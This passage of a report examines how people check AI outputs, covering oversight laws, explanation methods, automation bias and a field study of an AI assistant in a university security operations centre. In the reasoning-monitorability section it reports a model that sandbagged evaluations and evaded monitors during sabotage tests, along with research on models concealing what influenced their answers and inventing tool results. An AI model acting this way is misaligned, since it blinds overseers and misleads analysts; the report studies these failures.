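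California's test is more concrete. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A human reviewer counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information;
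- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer described earlier, who sees only a fraud score of 87 and two buttons, would fail this test even with full authority to press either one. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and, when a person requests it, explain the technology's logic and how it produced that person's outcome.

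In California, a decision falls outside the rules if a person is genuinely involved in making it. Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK test work similarly. This gives companies a reason to make their reviews genuine, but also to describe superficial reviews as genuine. The EU AI Act avoids this incentive because a high-risk system remains high-risk whether or not a person reviews its outputs.

### Bank models and refused credit in the United States

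US bank regulators have long focused on validating systems. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they said staff should validate a model by evaluating whether its design and assumptions are sound, monitoring whether it continues to work as intended, and comparing its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are objective enough to find a model's weaknesses and influential enough to get them fixed.

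Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new version will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, says the new version discusses validation, monitoring and governance, including the validation of vendor products (quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards.

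According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents but applies to other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud, but not a language-model agent that investigates the resulting alerts, even though the agent's reasoning may be harder to test. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, so this exclusion doesn't permit them to use an agent without testing it.

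Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents that the agencies withdrew on the same day, including a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, legally require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

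The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of an applicant's car. If that was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to show that using the factor was sensible. But a lender that cannot identify the main factors behind its model's result cannot comply, and the rule makes no exception for complex models.

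### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers far more kinds of AI output than these laws, but it is voluntary, and NIST can't fine a company for ignoring it. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it would define and document how people oversee a system, test whether the system is valid for its purpose, and explain the model so that users can interpret its output in context.

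The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is closer to the work of a SOC. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, also voluntary for private companies, to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. The guidance on defence would be most relevant to a SOC that uses AI to triage alerts.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effect if a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature rewards companies for following it. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

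### Four outputs compared

The table shows how these rules apply to a private company. It leaves out contractual duties, except for the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card payments.

| AI output | Duty to check it? | Duty to explain it? | In short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed security alert | Not each alert, though some rules require testing of the defences | No | Usually neither |
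| Merged code change | In some sectors, but software may do part or all of the review | No | Check only, in some sectors |
| Blocked payment | On request, if the block is automated and has serious effects | Usually in the EU, with exceptions for security and crime prevention | Explain, and sometimes both |
| Employee flagged as an insider threat | Depends on how the company uses the flag | Depends on how the company uses the flag | Often both, if the flag affects the person's job |

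In the invented SOC, no general rule requires an analyst to open any of the 1,784 alerts that the tool closes each day. The closest duties concern the company's defences as a whole. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to take suitable measures to secure personal data and, where appropriate, to test those measures regularly. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires procedures for handling incidents and for assessing whether security measures work. A company that had never measured its triage tool's miss rate would struggle to show that it had met either duty.

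Under PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, businesses must use automated tools at least once a day to review security event logs from systems that handle card data. So a rule that requires a review doesn't always require a person to do it.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms in the EU to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way, whether a person or an AI system wrote the change. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires a business to review its custom payment software for vulnerabilities before release, and permits automated review. If a person does the review, they must not be the code's author and must know secure coding techniques.

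AI coding tools make this separation harder to apply. When a developer asks an AI system for a change, it is safer to treat the developer as the author and have a colleague review the change. Otherwise, the developer could claim to be an independent reviewer because the AI wrote the code, and the only person checking the change would be the person who wanted it. If a rule requires only sign-off, the reviewer may be able to satisfy it by approving the change without comment.

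The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer. If possible, the bank must also give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. If it blocks a card, it must normally give the reasons unless this would compromise security. Anti-money-laundering laws can forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicion.

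Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a bank's block on a payment or account only if the decision is fully automated and its effects are serious enough. Losing access to wages for a week would probably qualify, but a declined coffee purchase would not. If the bank relies on its contract with the customer to justify the automated decision, the customer could demand human intervention and the explanation described in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The bank need not reveal its detection thresholds to a fraudster to comply, since it can ask the data protection authority or a court to decide what must remain secret.

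Customers in the United States have weaker rights here. Regulation B generally doesn't treat a declined purchase on an existing account as a refusal of credit, so it doesn't require the bank to give reasons. California's rules on automated decisions seldom help either, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

**An employee flagged as an insider threat.** Suppose a tool gives an engineer a high risk score because she downloaded 4,000 files at night. The Commission's draft guidelines leave it unclear whether this use is high-risk. They give employee risk profiling as an example of monitoring workers' behaviour, which is a high-risk use, but they exclude systems that employers use exclusively to protect property and company assets.

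Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends largely on how the company uses the score. If only the security team sees it and uses it to decide whether to protect the files, the company has a reasonable case for the exclusion. If the score also goes into the engineer's appraisal or supports her dismissal, the tool is no longer used exclusively to protect assets. From December 2027, the company would then have to tell staff about the tool, explain to the engineer what role it played in the decision, and have trained overseers with authority to override it. Because the tool profiles people, the provider could not claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

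The GDPR already applies. Locking an employee's account for an hour while an analyst investigates probably doesn't affect her significantly enough to fall under Article 22, but automatically suspending her without pay probably does. If a manager dismisses her after examining the logs and hearing that she was preparing a scheduled backup, the decision is not solely automated, even if it is unfair. That is harder to argue if the manager dismisses nearly everyone the tool flags, particularly after the SCHUFA ruling. California's rules on automated decisions also cover suspension and dismissal, so the company must be able to show that the manager looked at more than the score.

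## What can an explanation tell the person who must check an output?

When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the law often entitles that person to learn how the software used their data. A reviewer instead needs to find out whether the output is right.

Suppose a detection tool raises an alert because someone logged in to an engineer's account at 3 a.m. from a laptop the company has no record of. The tool could explain the alert in five ways.

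| Kind of explanation | What the analyst might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Unknown laptop: +40 points. Night login: +30 points. |
| Counterfactual | With a known laptop, there would have been no alert. |
| Confidence score | 80% likely to be an attack. |
| Written reasoning | This user rarely works at night and has no travel booked, so someone has probably stolen the password. |
| Cited evidence | The login record, and the result of a search in the laptop inventory. |

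Only the login record and the inventory search come from outside the AI model. The other explanations describe what the model computed or wrote, so they could all be accurate even if the engineer is simply working late on a new laptop.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, called features. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the members and the score is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

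Suppose the model gives these scores:

| Login | Score |
|---|---|
| Daytime, known laptop | 10 |
| Night, known laptop | 20 |
| Daytime, unknown laptop | 30 |
| Night, unknown laptop | 80 |

A daytime login on a known laptop scores 10. Changing the time to night adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 50 if it comes after the change of laptop (from 30 to 80). The Shapley value of the night login is the average of these two increases, which is 30. The unknown laptop adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 40. The two values add up to 70 points, the difference between the starting score of 10 and the final score of 80.

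With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present and |S| is the number of features in S. Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, so programs such as SHAP, a popular tool for this, often estimate the values. They must also decide what a "missing" feature looks like, usually by substituting values from other records, and a different choice of records can change the result.

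Shapley values also don't show how features combine. A second model might start at 10 and always add 30 for a night login and 40 for an unknown laptop. For this alert, it would produce the same score and the same Shapley values. But it would score a night login on a known laptop at 40, while the original model would score it at only 20. An analyst who sees only "+30" and "+40" can't tell the two models apart.

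*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats attributions as extra context for an analyst and warns that people can trust an unreliable model because it looks interpretable. The best use of an attribution is probably to decide what to check first, which in this case is whether the laptop is really unknown.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software finds one by altering the input, rerunning the model and keeping the smallest or most realistic change that reverses the result.

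If the tool raises an alert at 50 points, either of two changes would have prevented this one. A known laptop would have lowered the score to 20, and a daytime login would have lowered it to 30. Both counterfactuals are true, and an analyst who sees only one might overlook the other. Neither shows who was using the account. A counterfactual can also help an attacker, who would learn from the second one to log in during the day.

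A reviewer with access to the model can test a counterfactual by making the change to the input and running the model again. This matters with language models because a statement such as "I would have closed this alert if the laptop were known" is only the model's prediction about itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to evaluate explanations of language models' behaviour. One rerun may not be enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

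### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful only if it corresponds to how often the system is right. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the alerts it rates as 80% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks. Engineers can improve calibration by comparing past scores with what happened and adjusting the scores to match; without that comparison, a reviewer can't tell how likely an alert with a score of 80 is to be an attack.

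Even a perfectly calibrated tool can be useless. In the invented SOC, where 1% of alerts are attacks, a tool that rated every alert as 1% likely to be an attack would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the 20 attacks. A tool can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about a rare type of attack, since a few cases hardly affect the average.

An analyst also needs to know what score justifies action. Escalating makes sense when the expected cost of closing the alert is higher than the expected cost of escalating it. If p is the probability of an attack, Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule is to escalate when

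p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. An alert that a calibrated tool rates as 85% likely to be harmless still has a 15% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should escalate it, even though the rating sounds like a reason to close it.

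The ratio of ten is probably too low for a real SOC. At that ratio, the 198 false alarms in the invented SOC's escalation queue would cost more than missing the 18 attacks in it, so closing the whole queue unread would be cheaper.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in a simulation on recorded network traffic, with no human analysts. A simulated analyst who trusted the raw scores too much and escalated only at 70% or above missed more attacks than one who escalated at 50%. A higher threshold can never catch more attacks when the scores are the same, so the result illustrates how a bad threshold leads to missed attacks but provides no evidence of how real analysts read confidence scores.

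Some evidence shows how people respond to displays of uncertainty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. One intervention highlighted the words the language model was less certain about. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), highlighting reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and it did not reliably improve their judgement about when to rely on the model.

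### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes everything it has written so far as input when it generates the next piece of text, so the steps can influence the answer. But the answer doesn't have to depend on them, and factors the steps don't mention can also influence it.

Researchers usually plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

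*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the worst model acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer in 39.7% of cases, and the best did so in 89.9%. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9%. Earlier tests found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025.

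In a SOC, the hint might be a note on the ticket from a senior colleague who thinks the alert is a false alarm. The AI agent closes the alert, and its reasoning lists four log searches but doesn't mention the note. An analyst who reads the reasoning would believe that the agent closed the alert because of the logs and that it reached the same conclusion as the colleague independently.

Reviewers who see only the final answer are in a worse position. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the output of open-weight models for words related to the hints in their questions. These words appeared in 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A keyword search can't show whether a model admitted that the hint influenced it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers should ask for the full reasoning. Even the full reasoning can mislead. *Can We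 Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't reach its answer without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models from six families with cues they could follow only after a calculation too long to do without writing it down. The calculation generally appeared in the reasoning, where a reader could see it.

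This suggests that a reviewer can trust some parts of the text more than others. If an agent has to combine timestamps from five servers to reconstruct an intruder's route, the text will probably show the steps. But choosing between "close" and "escalate" doesn't require a long calculation, so a colleague's opinion could influence that choice without appearing in the text.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

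According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), developers' internal audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning in advanced models, although more powerful models do better. Monitorability, which is related to faithfulness but different from it, is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model card, quoted by The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain acts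 of sabotage.

These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall, and saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. So the results don't show that Astra routinely conceals its reasons when it triages an alert, but they weaken the case for treating its written reasoning as a safeguard. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

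Future models may write down even less of their reasoning, because a model that can do more calculation without writing would have less need to show its working. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design in which the network applies the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

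### What research on model internals can offer

Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from the activity inside the network. Boppana and colleagues used such probes and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) discusses their work and notes that such reasoning can be "performative".

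A company could learn from findings like this that a model's reasoning on a certain type of question is mostly for show, but they don't yet give a reviewer a practical tool. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools did not improve the evaluation of explanations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when its reasoning was switched on. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that uses a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have. Such a company can ask the vendor for faithfulness test results, but it still has to check individual outputs another way.

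### Cited evidence

A triage agent can attach the records behind its verdict, such as log entries or the result of a reputation check on a web address. Of the five kinds of explanation, only this one lets an analyst compare the verdict with something the model did not produce. The analyst must still check that the records are real, concern the right machine, and support the conclusion.

A model can report the result of a search it never ran. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation*, an account by a security software vendor, warns that a model may call a malicious program clean based on a made-up result from VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products. Elastic's evaluation therefore records every tool call as well as the model's final text. A reviewer also needs a record that links each claim to a search the model actually ran.

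A genuine record can also be irrelevant. In the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues, an alert contained a link to a VirusTotal page about known malware as background information. The assistant looked up the malware and reported it as if it had been on the computer in question, although its own search had found no matching activity there. An analyst who checked only that the VirusTotal page was real would have missed the mistake.

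The source of the evidence may be wrong too. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. They gave the models notes from a code analysis tool, but sometimes falsified the notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

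False assurances lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note separately raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

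Liu and Gao tested AI models, so their results don't show that human analysts make the same mistake. A SOC still faces a similar risk, because analysts investigate reports of malware but seldom recheck alerts closed as harmless.

### Do explanations make people more careful?

A persuasive explanation makes people more willing to accept an output, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Even a faithful one can persuade an analyst to accept a wrong verdict, such as one based on an empty search.

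Experiments from before 2025, mostly with other kinds of AI system, gave mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations can lead people to accept more correct and incorrect recommendations alike, without improving how well the person and AI perform together. But explanations sometimes helped. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were hard, because checking a suggested route took much less effort than finding one, but made little difference when the mazes were easy.

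Liu and Gao similarly report that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two other conditions, noting that explanations can help when people have to engage with them actively or have an outside incentive to do so.

The closest test with language models is *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a preregistered experiment from 2025, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that, in this experiment, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. Several reviews from 2026 cite this result,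 but they all refer to the same experiment, so they aren't replications.

Sources make an answer easier to check, which fits the finding from the mazes. But the experiment supports that explanation only indirectly, because it compared features of the answers and did not vary the effort of checking relative to the effort of doing the task.

*Is That Clear?* notes that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In the university SOC, a follow-up question exposed the web domain the assistant had invented. The same review reports that interventions that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, even though people like them less. A company that chooses a review screen by asking its analysts which one they prefer may therefore choose one that is less effective at reducing over-reliance.

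*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and how reliable it is. In the experiments so far, presenting evidence has worked better, provided people can check it quickly.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues saw how much the format of evidence can matter. Two doctoral researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where they trained and worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. They noticed that analysts spent most of their time copying values between systems and little on the final judgement. They built an AI assistant to do the copying and left the judgement to the analysts.

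The assistant used read-only tools to look up suspicious outside addresses in reputation services, search the logs for the computer that had contacted them, and identify that computer's owner. It then drafted a report in the analysts' usual format. Analysts could inspect every search behind the report, ask questions, request more work, or rewrite the assistant's standing instructions.

The researchers gave experienced analysts access to the assistant for the last four months. At first, the assistant presented its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one repeated every search by hand. In more than four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on only three of the study's tickets.

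On 28 May 2026, the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind each search, as analysts had always done in their own reports. The software that ran the searches captured the images, and the language model could not have invented them because it could produce only text. An analyst could quickly confirm a result from the screenshot instead of repeating the search.

Analysts used the assistant on 105 more tickets by the end of July and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of them. In the last four weeks of the deployment, they used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots may not explain all of this growth, because analysts were also customising the assistant, and in July the researchers improved the layout of its reports.

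The analysts reused text from the assistant's drafts on 98 of the 108 tickets, or 91%. They filed 35 drafts word for word, used parts of 63 and wrote ten reports from scratch. But they kept the assistant's verdict on only 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets, usually keeping most of the investigation.

Many of these disagreements arose because analysts knew things the assistant couldn't look up. It rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same type of internet tunnel, which makes a private computer reachable from outside. Students at the university often set up such tunnels, so analysts considered them normal. The analysts were probably right in most cases, but how common the tunnels are doesn't show whether a particular one is harmless.

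The high rate of reuse shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but the study did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. The analysts read the assistant's draft before deciding, so their agreement with it isn't an independent check. On seven tickets, the assistant reported an attack and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the assistant (the malware mistake) and the other six matters of judgement. Nobody reinvestigated a sample of tickets without seeing the drafts, so an error that both the assistant and the analyst missed would not appear in the results.

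The time savings are also uncertain. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers compared their measured times with their own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
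| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

Banstola and colleagues estimate from these figures and follow-up interviews that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to use it on and may have picked those it handled well. For A5, the comparison shows a saving only if most of the tickets were complex. Analysts could also have closed tickets faster by checking them less, and the timings don't show whether they did.

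The researchers evaluated their own tool at one university, with analysts whom managers had selected for their experience. The SOC had not officially approved the assistant, which the researchers acknowledge may have made analysts more careful. Near the end, A2 told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", their name for the assistant. Someone who depends on a tool may check it less closely than someone trying it out.

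### Keeping evidence apart from the model's conclusions

Some vendors now build a similar separation into their products. *Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare* (Cloudflare, 7 October 2026) describes a team of AI agents that analyses alerts for customers of the internet infrastructure company's Managed Defense service. Fixed, deterministic software gathers the records, and a model interprets them in a separate step. Human analysts then receive the recommendations. This is Cloudflare's account of its own product, so it is not independent evidence that the design helps analysts catch more errors.

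The design helps a reviewer because the model can't invent records that ordinary software collects and shows directly to the analyst. The analyst can also repeat a search and get the same result if the data hasn't changed. But the model can still misread a genuine record, as the university's assistant did with the malware page, and the fixed searches may leave out a log the analyst needs.

Elastic goes further and lets fixed database queries make some of the decisions. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, also a vendor's own account, these queries close obvious false alarms before they reach an AI model, and AI agents investigate the rest. An engineer can read a query and see exactly why it closed an alert, so the query is a faithful explanation of the decision. But a query that is too broad will close the alerts for every real attack that matches it,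 so someone has to review the query and test it on past attacks.

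## How well do people catch the errors of an AI system?

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by closing an attack alert because an AI tool rated it harmless. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch tends to neglect the one that seldom goes wrong.

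A reviewer can avoid an error of commission by examining the output closely, but avoiding an error of omission requires searching where nothing suggests a problem, which takes longer and usually turns up nothing.

### What people overlook when an AI system reviews first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs. In a third of the 72 reviews analyzed, the developer worked without help. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, the developer received a list of every planted flaw, which the researchers presented as an AI review.

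GPT-4 found 42% of the planted flaws on average. The developers who started from its reviews found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without help. They kept most of GPT-4's comments but found hardly any of the planted flaws it had missed. They also looked in fewer places, commenting on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the developers working alone. They didn't save time either, even with the complete list, because they had to check each comment against the code.

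A current model would probably find more of the flaws. But the experiment suggests that a company can't assume a human reviewer will find what the AI reviewer missed.

In the university SOC, the analysts' corrections also almost always called for less action or a less serious verdict. They removed a recommended action on 34 tickets but, as Banstola and colleagues note, never added one. They made the verdict more serious on only two tickets, both of which the assistant had rated uncertain. The assistant rated 38 alerts as harmless, and the study's counts imply that the analysts closed all 38 as harmless. All 38 may really have been harmless. But if reviewers correct only false alarms, they save the SOC some work without protecting it from missed attacks.

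### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a higher proportion of targets when the targets are rare. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found a similar effect in a security task in 2018. Their participants handled 300 emails in simulated office work, and attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages, rather than 5% or 20%.

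Signal detection theory helps explain this. It distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell attacks from harmless alerts (sensitivity) and how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging an attack (the criterion).

Suppose the invented SOC asks an analyst to go through all 1,784 alerts that its tool closes each day. She catches 70% of the missed attacks, which is her hit rate, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts. On an average day, she finds 1.4 of the two missed attacks and raises about 89 false flags. Her sensitivity, written d′, is

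d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-flag rate) = 0.524 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.17.

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that the evidence for attacks and the evidence for harmless alerts follow bell curves of equal width.

After weeks in which nearly every flag turns out to be false, the analyst becomes more reluctant to flag alerts and flags only 1% of the harmless ones. If her sensitivity stays the same, z(hit rate) falls to 2.17 − 2.33 = −0.16, or a hit rate of about 44%.

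| Invented reviewer | Hit rate | Attacks found a day | False flags a day | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of harmless alerts | 70% | 1.4 | 89 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Flags 1% of harmless alerts | 44% | 0.9 | 18 | 2.17 | 1.24 |

The criterion is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-flag rate)], and a higher value means that the reviewer wants more evidence.

If the analyst wanted only to be right as often as possible, she would be even more reluctant to flag alerts. There are 891 harmless closures for every missed attack, so she would make the fewest mistakes with a criterion of ln(891) ÷ d′, or about 3.1, and would catch only 2% of the missed attacks. Flagging 5% of harmless alerts makes sense only if missing an attack is about 260 times as bad as raising a false flag. A SOC that judges its reviewers on overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to miss attacks.

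AI recommendations can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 members of the public judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but people who received them needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

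A company that measured only accuracy would not notice such a shift. The experiment doesn't show which way a triage tool would move an analyst's criterion, because a word puzzle is very different from a queue where most recommendations are to close the alert.

### How often people catch wrong outputs

The 70% hit rate in the example is invented, and programmers did worse in a recent experiment with AI-generated code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Each participant saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong.

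The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and written explanations did not help overall. One wrong assertion was for a function that listed the items two lists had in common. It would have rejected a correct result whenever an item appeared twice in the first list, but only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the problem.

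If flagging a wrong assertion counts as a hit, these results give a d′ of about 0.6. With that sensitivity, the analyst in the invented SOC would catch only about 15% of the missed attacks while flagging 5% of the harmless alerts. This shows how much the example depends on the reviewer's skill, but it is not a forecast, because checking alerts is a different task. Wrong assertions were also far more common in the experiment than wrong closures are in the SOC.

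Programmers who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. In follow-up sessions, ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked. They did well when they could compare each part of the assertion with a matching part of the function's description, but they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases when they relied on intuition.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

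| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. They may make mistakes less often in everyday work, because the researchers chose the suggestions themselves and deliberately built up trust in them.

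Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of participants from the general public and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to correct a problem before the system presented its information. Catch rates depend on how hard the task is, how often the AI system is wrong, and how researchers count errors, so no single rate applies to every job.

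There is little evidence from security work. The closest field study, by Banstola and colleagues in the university SOC, provides no catch rate because they considered controlled experiments unfeasible. Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues gave over-reliance the highest risk rating in almost every interview, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a language model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and the gradual growth of trust. One SOC manager said people skip a review because the tool has worked well, then skip it "again and again". The interviews recorded practitioners' concerns and didn't measure how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

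### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

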